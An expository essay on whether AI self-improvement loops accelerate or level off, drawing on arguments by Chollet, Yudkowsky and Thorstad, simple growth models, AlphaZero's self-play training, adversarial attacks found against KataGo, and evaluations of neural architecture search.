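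Chollet treats a mind as one part of a larger system that includes a body, tools and a culture, so a clever person who grows up alone in the jungle achieves little. He therefore compares improving only an AI's "brain" to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while everything else stays at the old pace. He adds that no single person can design an AI greater than themselves, but that civilization may be able to, using books, computers and the work of countless people. He expects future AIs to contribute to that shared effort without outpacing it.

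He also points out that self-improving loops are common. Manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, and investors reinvest their returns. Science builds on its own results, yet he judges that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He argues that such loops settle into steady or slowing progress because other parts of the system become bottlenecks.

Yudkowsky replies that the world economy is such a loop and has grown exponentially. He also notes that chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, which did not stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. The two disagree less about bottlenecks than they seem to, because Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks exist but disputes how much they slow progress. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might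 go only 50 times as fast.

Some of Chollet's evidence is out of date. In 2017 he wrote that AI systems were extremely specialized, able to play Go or sort images into 10,000 categories, but a single language model can now write software, work on proofs and help with AI research. He also wrote that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920. But Sunehag describes how, in September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. Chollet's premise about surroundings still holds, since those agents drew on mathematics that people had built up over centuries.

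### Thorstad on the difficulty of finding ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times ours. Fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but its growth has since slowed.

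Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than 40 approved drugs, but in the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. Thorstad argues that this difficulty comes from the research problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

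The best-known measurement concerns Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. At that level of difficulty, a workforce of the early-1970s size would need about 36 years per doubling. An earlier version of the paper (2017) reported that research productivity also fell outside the chip industry, by about 5% a year for crop yields and by a factor of 41 since the 1930s for the US economy as a whole.

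Chip design is itself a loop, because engineers design new chips with software that runs on existing ones. Despite whatever help the better computers gave, the industry needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the pace. There were 21 or so doublings in that period, so each took about 14% more researchers than the one before. The gains were real, but they continued at the same pace only because companies kept hiring.

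Thorstad also answers Chalmers, who supported his premise of equal gains with the example of Alan Turing. Turing's abilities differed modestly from an average person's, but he helped invent the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy gains. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him and still much worse at designing computers.

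His argument from performance measures is weaker. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and Go. But those gains are in Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten points for each one the opponent takes, and a player with an 800-point lead is expected to score a hundred. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the ratio of expected scores, and the data don't show which of the two measures intelligence.

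Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially. The task horizon is now a candidate. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. This removes one of Thorstad's premises but does not refute the argument from depletion, because rapidly rising spending could produce steady doubling, as it did with chips.

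### Salvaggio on the "self" in self-improvement

In his November 2026 essay, Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He starts from Chen and colleagues' observation that every improvement loop relies on a signal in place of human judgment. A signal that works for one task, such as a test suite for code, may not work for another, such as deciding which experiment to run. The "self" that improves may therefore be only the part of the system with a good signal. Salvaggio holds that a model cannot yet produce equally good signals for every part of itself.

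He also argues that a closed loop tends to narrow, because agents copied from one trained model approach problems alike and drift toward the same tasks. He compares the result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and concludes that a loop needs varied input to keep amplifying anything useful.

The essay is recent, so little of its evidence is out of date, though the failed research agents it describes date from the summer of 2026. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that thousands of agents can work together for days without stalling. It still fits Salvaggio's distinction, because a computer can check a proof.

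### Where the two views part

Suppose each round of a loop makes the designer g times as productive, but the next equal gain takes d times as much work. If the first round takes time T, the second takes T × d/g, the third T × (d/g)², and so on. The loop therefore slows down if d is greater than g and speeds up if d is smaller.

The table starts with a 30-day round and sets g at 1.2, so the designer becomes 20% more productive each time.

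| Round | Designer's productivity at the start | Days needed if d = 1.3 | Days needed if d = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 62 | 14 |
| 20 | 32 | 137 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 198 | 306 | 2.4 |

With d at 1.3, improvement never stops. The designer gets better in every round, but the rounds become less frequent, so the curve of progress over time flattens. The loop completes 27 rounds in the first 3,000 days and only 55 in the first 30,000, which is about twice the progress in ten times as long.

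With d at 1.1, each round takes 11/12 as long as the one before. The total for all rounds, however many there are, is

T × (1 + 11/12 + (11/12)² + …) = 12T.

Infinitely many rounds would fit into 360 days, and the designer's productivity would become infinite.

Physical limits break the formula well before that. If every round includes a training run that cannot take less than three days, the formula fails at round 28, where it predicts a round of 2.9 days, and rounds stop getting shorter. Chips and electricity are also finite, and d must rise as a design nears the best possible. Yudkowsky's caution applies here, because a limit can still be far off. By round 28, the designer in the example is 137 times as productive as at the start.

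Neither number stays constant in practice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI developers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. As developers use up these gains, d rises. In the paper's model, g depends in the long run on whichever grows more slowly, the computing power available to AI systems doing research (counting efficiency gains) or their ability to take over tasks that only people could do.

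Estimates for AI development differ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates very roughly that each one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to make research 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Even if AI had made research four times as productive over the period studied, which the paper considers very likely too high, the gain would be only 9% per point. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches the opposite conclusion about a future in which AI does all the work of AI development. It names two obstacles, the time needed to train each new model and the fixed supply of computing power, and judges that there are plausible ways around both. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also examines how much the second obstacle matters. The two conclusions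 are compatible because the productivity gain per point could rise sharply once people no longer limit the pace.

### A reproduction number for improvements

Epidemiologists ask whether each infection leads to more than one further infection. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to research with a "recursive reproduction number":

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the rate at which greater AI capability raises research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small extra improvement leads to larger ones later if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1.

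Apart from delays, this is the d/g condition in another form. For equal steps in capability, R equals log g divided by log d. When g is 1.2, R is about 1.9 if d is 1.1 and about 0.7 if d is 1.3. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) derives the same threshold from a standard equation in the economics of innovation.

Burtsev's version adds the delay τ between an improvement and its effect on later research. A small lead can grow at a rate of at most (ln R)/τ, however much effort a laboratory applies. If R is 1.9 and the delay is half a year, the lead takes at least six months to double. In this model, more staff or computers speed up progress but leave R unchanged, so rapid progress alone does not show that a loop is amplifying itself.

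If a line of research has a limited number of discoveries to offer, σ rises without bound as they run out, and R eventually falls below 1. This is the levelling-off view in mathematical form. Burtsev's simulations show that a loop can still speed up progress a great deal before it levels off. Without feedback from AI to research, the model reaches an illustrative threshold for human-level AI in 24 years. Feedback that pushes R only slightly above 1 for a while shortens this to 12.9 years. Even when R never reaches 1, feedback brings a second, higher threshold forward from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the possibilities, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly.

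Two further results suggest that overall progress can continue even if a single loop levels off. A new method can make more discoveries possible and raise R above 1 again, so progress may come as a series of bursts. Laboratories that learn from one another can also form a network whose R is above 1 even when each laboratory's own R is below 1.

### Questions for the cases

The values of g and d differ from system to system, and general arguments cannot supply them. Working examples can, if the evidence answers these questions:

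- Where did the gain come from? It may have come from new information about the world, from working out the consequences of information the designer already had, or simply from a bigger computing budget.
- What did people supply? Engineers may have chosen the search space, written the checker or discarded bad results.
- Does a second round add anything? One successful round is compatible with any value of d/g. A loop may even reach a fixed point straight away.
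- Does the checker hold? If it does not, the measured gains may continue after the real ones have stopped.
- Is the successor a better designer? If it is not, g is 1, and any increase in difficulty makes the next round slower.

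## Where AlphaZero's added strength came from

AlphaGo Zero and the more general AlphaZero learn from their own look-ahead, as Samuel's checkers program did, but they use a neural network instead of his weighted features. DeepMind tested the AlphaGo Zero network with and without look-ahead, which shows how much each contributed.

### One round of the loop

For any position, the network gives each move a probability, which serves as a first guess at what to play. It also estimates the final result for the player to move, as a value between −1 and +1.

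The program then looks ahead with a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition takes one simulation, which starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path. At each fork, the simulation follows the move *a* with the highest score:

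Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have followed move *a*, or zero if none have. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have followed it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is larger for moves with a high P(a) and few simulations. It shrinks as a move accumulates simulations, so in the long run the search keeps choosing a move only if Q(a) is high.

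AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds running 1,600 simulations for each move in its training games. For the first 30 moves of a game, it gave each candidate move a new probability equal to its share of the simulations, then picked at random according to these probabilities so that its games would vary. After that, it played the move with the most simulations.

When a game ends, the rules determine the winner. Each position in the game becomes a training example with two targets, the search's probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

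(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²,

where v is the network's value and p(a) its probability for each move. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The second penalizes differences between the network's first guess and the search's conclusion. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from memorizing its examples. The updated network then guides the search in the next round of games.

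### A position with two moves

Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 40%. The position right after A has a value of +0.2 for the player choosing between them. But the opponent has a strong reply, and the position after it has a value of −0.6 for the same player. Every position the search examines beyond B has a value of +0.3. With c set to 1, a search of ten simulations includes these steps:

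| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (the network's favorite breaks the tie) | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.57 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.65 | B | +0.3 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.50 | B | +0.3 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | B | +0.3 |

The simulations missing from the table also follow B. The final count is two for A and eight for B, so the search has moved the split between A and B from 60/40 to 20/80. The network's weights stayed the same throughout. The split changed because the search took into account a reply by the opponent that the rules allowed but the network's first guess had missed. The network had enough information but too little computation.

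For this position, the second term of the loss is −(0.2 × ln 0.6 + 0.8 × ln 0.4), or about 0.84. It reaches its minimum of about 0.50 when the network outputs 20/80. Training adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to 20/80, and because the same weights handle every position, the network's output also changes in similar positions that were never searched.

If the network learns to answer exactly 20/80 and the values stay the same, a second search of ten simulations follows A once and B nine times. A third search starts from 10/90 and never follows A, so the loop has reached a fixed point for this position. This is harmless if B is the better move, but if A led to a win ten moves later, the loop would no longer find it. During training, AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search might try any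 move.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same method and described its general form, which they called expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A fast "apprentice", usually a neural network, learns to imitate a slow "expert", usually a tree search. The improved apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger for the next round. In each round, the apprentice can improve at most to the expert's level, and how close it gets depends on how well it imitates the expert.

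The experiments used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The first expert was a plain tree search that judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game, 10,000 times per move. A network trained to imitate this expert won 87 of 162 games against it without searching, so the two were about equally strong.

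The researchers then put that network inside the search, and the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. The network doubled the search time, but a plain search given twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the standard plain search. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing better continuations to examine, not from extra time. Later in training, apprentices playing without search comfortably beat the experts of earlier rounds.

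### How AlphaGo Zero was stronger than itself

In the three days of training before its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It had already overtaken that version after 36 hours. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then rated the result against earlier versions:

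| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

The first and last rows use the same weights. The gap between them is 2,130 rating points, which implies that the network with search would score more than 200,000 points for each one scored by the network alone. That ratio can't be checked directly because it is calculated by chaining results between players of more similar strength, but the difference is clearly very large. Here, "stronger than itself" means that a network with time to search is stronger than the same network playing its first guess. The network is trained on targets produced by the search and learns to reach similar conclusions without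 it.

Without search, the network rates 684 points below AlphaGo Lee, the version that lost 100–0, so the program needed search during its games as well as training to win that match. But the network alone came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, which needed a search running on 176 graphics processors to reach its level.

### What people supplied

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and this turned out to be an advantage. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used hand-designed features. It lost to the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11.

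People designed the network, and two of their design choices together added roughly 1,200 Elo points. The researchers measured this by training four networks of different designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Replacing the earlier type of network with a residual network, a design borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 points. Combining the move probabilities and the value in a single network added about another 600.

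People also supplied the rules, which let the program simulate moves exactly when looking ahead and score finished games without error. The network's input had the shape of the board. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, so the training procedure used each position to produce eight examples. An automatic tuning method set the details of the search, and the engineers chose the learning rate.

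To guard against bad updates, the designers also replaced the current best network only if the new one won more than 55% of 400 games against it. Between two equally strong players, the number of wins would have a standard deviation of about 10 around an average of 200, so an update with no benefit would pass about 2% of the time. AlphaZero later dropped this test and always used its latest network, without any apparent harm.

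The learning procedure itself improves only when people change it. KataGo, an open Go program released in 2019, adds several hand-designed changes to AlphaZero's method, such as training the network to predict which player will own each point on the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) credits these changes with making learning several orders of magnitude more efficient than in earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo.

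### The same algorithm in chess and shogi

AlphaZero was a test of whether the method depended on anything specific to Go. It used the same algorithm and general network design for chess, shogi and Go, and no longer relied on board symmetry. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. The match allowed one minute per move, which is not the usual time limit when such programs compete.

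*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, a later paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, made the comparison more convincing. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps.

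Stockfish could not use AlphaZero's specialized chips, so nobody could give the two programs exactly equal computing power. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, and still won with only a tenth of Stockfish's time. Its strength came from choosing which positions to examine and judging them well, rather than from examining more of them.

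AlphaZero's added strength came partly from its search, which averages many evaluations. The network's errors tend to cancel out when some evaluations are too high and others too low. Stockfish's search judged the current position by the evaluation at the end of the single best line, so one badly overrated position could determine the choice.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of chess training and finished after nine, but it used 5,000 specialized chips to generate its games. Those chips produced 44 million games in 45,000 chip-hours, which is more than five years of work for one chip. Such a program can practice on this scale only because the rules let it simulate each game exactly and with little computation.

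Each game also needed its own training run. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The learning algorithm, which people wrote, carried over between games, but the skill the program acquired did not.

### Exchanging training for search

If training stores the results of search in the network, then a better-trained network should need less search to play equally well. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this reduction in Hex. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. With ten times as much computing during training, a network could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

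Whether exchanging search for training saves compute overall depends on how often the program plays. Suppose training uses T compute and search uses S over all the games the program will ever play. Ten times the training uses an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces the total once S is more than about 9.6T. A program that plays only a few games should therefore search more, while one that plays millions should train more. Jones's explanation of why search during play doesn't simply take less compute is that search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

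He also found that, between random and perfect play, ten times the computing added about 500 Elo points, so each further 100 points took about 1.6 times as much computing as the 100 before. In the d/g condition, this means d/g was about 1.6 for a 100-point step. That figure already includes any help the loop got from its own better games, because the measurements cover the whole training process. On fixed hardware, the loop therefore slows down steadily, as the levelling-off view predicts.

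A player with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that such a player would win exactly two-thirds of the time in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins. Perhaps playing Hex well amounts to trying many strategies and keeping the best, though Jones treats the similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

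### Where the loop stops

All of Jones's training runs eventually plateaued. On the 9×9 board, the best players matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at that size, so they could not improve further. The fastest run reached that level in just under three hours on one graphics card. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven, so if the trend continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much as a 9×9 one.

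Smaller networks stopped short of perfect play. The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* reports a similar pattern for two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. With enough training, ratings settled on a limiting curve that depended on the size of the network. Past that point, more rounds of training add little, and someone has to supply a larger network for play to improve much further.

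The loop can also stop because the search and the network share a mistake. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search will usually misjudge them too, since it relies on the same network to evaluate what it finds. Averaging removes errors only when they point in different directions. If neither side in self-play knows how to exploit the mistake, the game results will never reveal it.

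### A weakness that self-play missed

KataGo turned out to have a mistake of this kind. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest version available at the time, which had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. Even without search, that version played as well as top professionals.

The attacking program learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, not against itself. It used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and it trained only on its own moves because it was meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, this attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

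They trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the entire ring. For most of the game KataGo's network predicts a win with more than 99% confidence, and the prediction often collapses just one move before the capture. The attack also works against the original program, without the repair:

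| Simulations KataGo ran per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations, and 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move even on powerful home computers. More search helps, but not nearly enough to remove the weakness.

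Amateur Go players beat the attacker, although it beats a program that defeats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this because they place all players on one scale. A high rating therefore shows that a program does well against the kinds of opponents it has met, but it is weak evidence about the program's worst possible result.

A Go expert on the research team learned the technique from the attacker's games and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would normally make victory almost certain for a professional who received it. Others have since used the technique against several other leading Go programs, so the weakness is not specific to one training run.

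### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This training stopped the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested whether it would also stop new attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

An attacker that continued training against newer versions of KataGo won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. It still used a ring of stones, but the ring was bigger and had a different shape. Another attacker found an unrelated way to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and it won 91% of its games against a version from December 2023 that ran 512 simulations per move.

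The researchers next ran nine rounds in which they trained a defender against the latest attacker, then a new attacker against that defender. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of the time at 65,536 simulations per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of its games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the defender had gained some protection.

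In their third attempt, the researchers changed the type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might therefore learn a local way of judging whether stones are safe, which fails for large groups. The researchers trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached a professional level of play, but an attacker still beat it in 78% of games.

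This result makes self-play a more likely cause, as the researchers suggest. A program that only plays opponents with the same tendencies is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. AlphaGo Zero showed a milder sign of this when it learned only late in training about ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners study early.

The defenses failed to generalize, but each took little computing to learn once the attack was known. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose training against a varied population of opponents, or looking for ways to find attacks with less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such way, a method called MADRID that searches for situations in which a trained player does badly and doesn't need to train an attacker.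 It should reduce the computing needed to find weaknesses, though a defender must still learn something more general than the examples it sees.

### Nim

KataGo's trouble is with positions that rarely arise in normal play, but self-play also struggles with ordinary positions in the children's game of Nim. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and in the usual version whoever takes the last object wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in every position, unlike chess, where each player can move only their own pieces.

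A short calculation gives perfect play. Write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against best play, and otherwise that player can win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the columns are

```
3 = 0 1 1
4 = 1 0 0
5 = 1 0 1
```

The left and right columns each have two ones, but the middle column has only one. Taking two objects from the pile of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which gives every column an even number of ones, so the opponent is in a losing position. Taking one object instead leaves 2, 4 and 5, and the opponent can win.

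A rule like this is hard for a neural network to learn because partial information is useless. Suppose no pile has more than seven objects and one pile is hidden. The hidden pile has eight possible sizes, counting zero, and exactly one of them makes the position lost, whatever the visible piles are. A player who sees every pile but one therefore learns nothing about who is winning. In Go, a player who sees most of the board can usually make a good guess about who is winning.

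A network that cannot estimate who is winning gives the search little useful guidance. The search can correct the network's estimates only where it reaches the end of the game, which takes too long when there are many piles. The search results are then poor training targets, so the next network is hardly better than the last.

In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis tested an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and found that adjusting its settings hardly helped. They argue that several problems compound one another during self-play, so the difficulty goes beyond learning odd and even counts. Nim's rules are simpler than Go's and provide an equally perfect simulator and checker. But they conclude that mastering such games will take substantial changes to the learning algorithm, which is the one part AlphaZero cannot change for itself.

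## How much of the success of neural architecture search people supplied

Engineers made two changes to AlphaGo Zero's network that added roughly 1,200 Elo points, and the program could not have made either change itself. Developers normally choose a network's architecture, meaning its layers, their sizes and the connections between them, before training. Neural architecture search gives this design work to a program.

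Within two years of the first method, networks designed by neural architecture search held accuracy records in image recognition. But people had supplied the search spaces and training methods, and several teams then tested how much the searches had contributed.

### A controller that describes networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network, the controller, to design others. For images, they tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The controller designed convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across an image to detect patterns. For each layer, it chose the filters' height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers fed into that layer. Even ignoring the choice of connections, there are 64¹⁵ possible networks with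 15 layers, or about 10²⁷.

A training program builds the network that the controller has described, trains it on 45,000 images and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward R is the cube of that accuracy. The program then moves the controller's weights θ in the direction

Σ (R − b) × ∇ log P(choice),

where the sum covers every choice in the description, P is the probability that the controller gave to that choice, and b is a running average of earlier results. Suppose the controller gives each filter height a probability of 25% and picks 3. If recent networks averaged 90% accuracy and this one reaches 92%, R − b is about 0.05, and a large step might raise the probability of 3 to 35%. Every other choice in the description gets the same credit, including any that did harm. Only the average over many networks separates the good choices from the bad.

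Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks this way, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). Their best result was an error rate of 3.65%, against 3.74% for DenseNet, a similar network designed by people. A more elaborate DenseNet did better, at 3.46%.

People made several of the decisions behind the 3.65% error rate. When the controller chose only filters and connections, its best network had an error rate of 5.50%. Letting it also choose how far each filter moves at a time made the search harder and resulted in an error rate of 6.01%. The error rate fell to 4.47% when the researchers allowed two layers that shrink the image, at positions they had fixed, and had the controller design layers in blocks of three. They then reached 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. They had also tuned the training settings of the winning design separately.

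The same method designed a recurrent cell, the unit that language models of the time applied to each word in turn. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best human design. Lower perplexity means the model is less uncertain about the next word. The cell also beat the LSTM, the usual cell, at predicting single characters, and it slightly improved a translation system that engineers had tuned for the LSTM. Zoph and Le added it to TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks.

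### Cheaper searches

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, reduced the computation needed by giving the controller less to design. It designed two small modules, called cells, using 13 operations that the researchers had chosen because they were common in published networks. People then stacked copies of the cells in a fixed pattern. The search took 2,000 GPU-days (500 GPUs for four days), compared with 22,400 GPU-days for the earlier method.

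The resulting network, NASNet, had an error rate of 2.40% on CIFAR-10, against a previous record of 2.56%. Both networks were trained with cutout, which blanks out part of each image so that the network learns to use the rest. Without cutout, NASNet's error rate was 2.97%, slightly worse than the 2.86% of the human-designed network that had held the record. Cutout lowered NASNet's error rate by 0.57 percentage points, more than three times its 0.16-point lead over the previous record.

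The cells worked well on tasks other than CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, a bigger stack of the cells classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design. An unpublished human design was as accurate but needed nearly twice as much computation per image. The cells also improved a system that locates objects in photographs.

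*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept NASNet's search space but replaced the controller with evolution. The program maintains a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate, changes one operation or connection in the copy, and trains the result. It then discards the oldest network in the population, so a design lasts only if its descendants also score well. After 20,000 networks, which took 450 GPUs about a week, evolution had matched the controller's accuracy, and it had improved faster early on. An enlarged version of its best network, AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

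Both methods train every candidate from scratch. Weight sharing avoids this by using a single set of weights for all candidates, so a new design starts with weights already trained in earlier designs. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced the idea in a system called ENAS and reported a search that took under 16 hours on one GPU, less than a thousandth of the computation used before. Another method, DARTS, gives each possible operation an adjustable strength, trains the strengths alongside the shared weights, and keeps the strongest operations.

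### Comparisons with random designs

If most designs in a search space are good, a search can return an excellent network while contributing very little. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two comparisons. Random sampling draws a single design, which measures the average quality of the search space. Random search draws many designs, tests them and returns the best, which measures what trial and selection achieve without learning from earlier trials.

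Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing as DARTS used. One version used early stopping. Each design began with a single pass through the training data, and at each stage only the best quarter went on to train four times as long, which let the search try more than 700 designs. The other version used weight sharing.

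| Search method | Cost in GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Controller designing whole networks | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| Controller designing cells (NASNet, small version) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| Controller with weight sharing (ENAS) | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
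| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |

All the networks except the first used cutout. The compute figures are only roughly comparable because the GPUs differed, and the figure for ENAS leaves out any repeat searches. Random search with weight sharing came within 0.07 percentage points of DARTS, although its error averaged 2.92% over six runs. An earlier random baseline looked much worse, at 3.29%, but it tried only 24 designs.

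The language results are less favorable to architecture search. In the comparison that Li and Talwalkar compiled, an ordinary LSTM with better training methods reached a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank, where lower is better. Zoph and Le's new cell reached 62.4 with more than twice as many weights. Later searches reached about 55.5, but an LSTM with an improved output layer, which people designed, did better than all of them at 54.4.

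In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared designs from ten runs of each search method with ten random designs trained in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the random designs averaged 96.48% accuracy. Among the search methods, DARTS averaged 96.62%, ENAS 96.76%, NAO 96.86% and BayesNAS 95.99%. The researchers concluded that none of the methods was significantly better than random sampling. Their statistical tests suggest that ENAS and NAO had a real advantage on CIFAR-10, but it was less than half a percentage point for each. On the Penn Treebank, DARTS and NAO did worse than the random designs.

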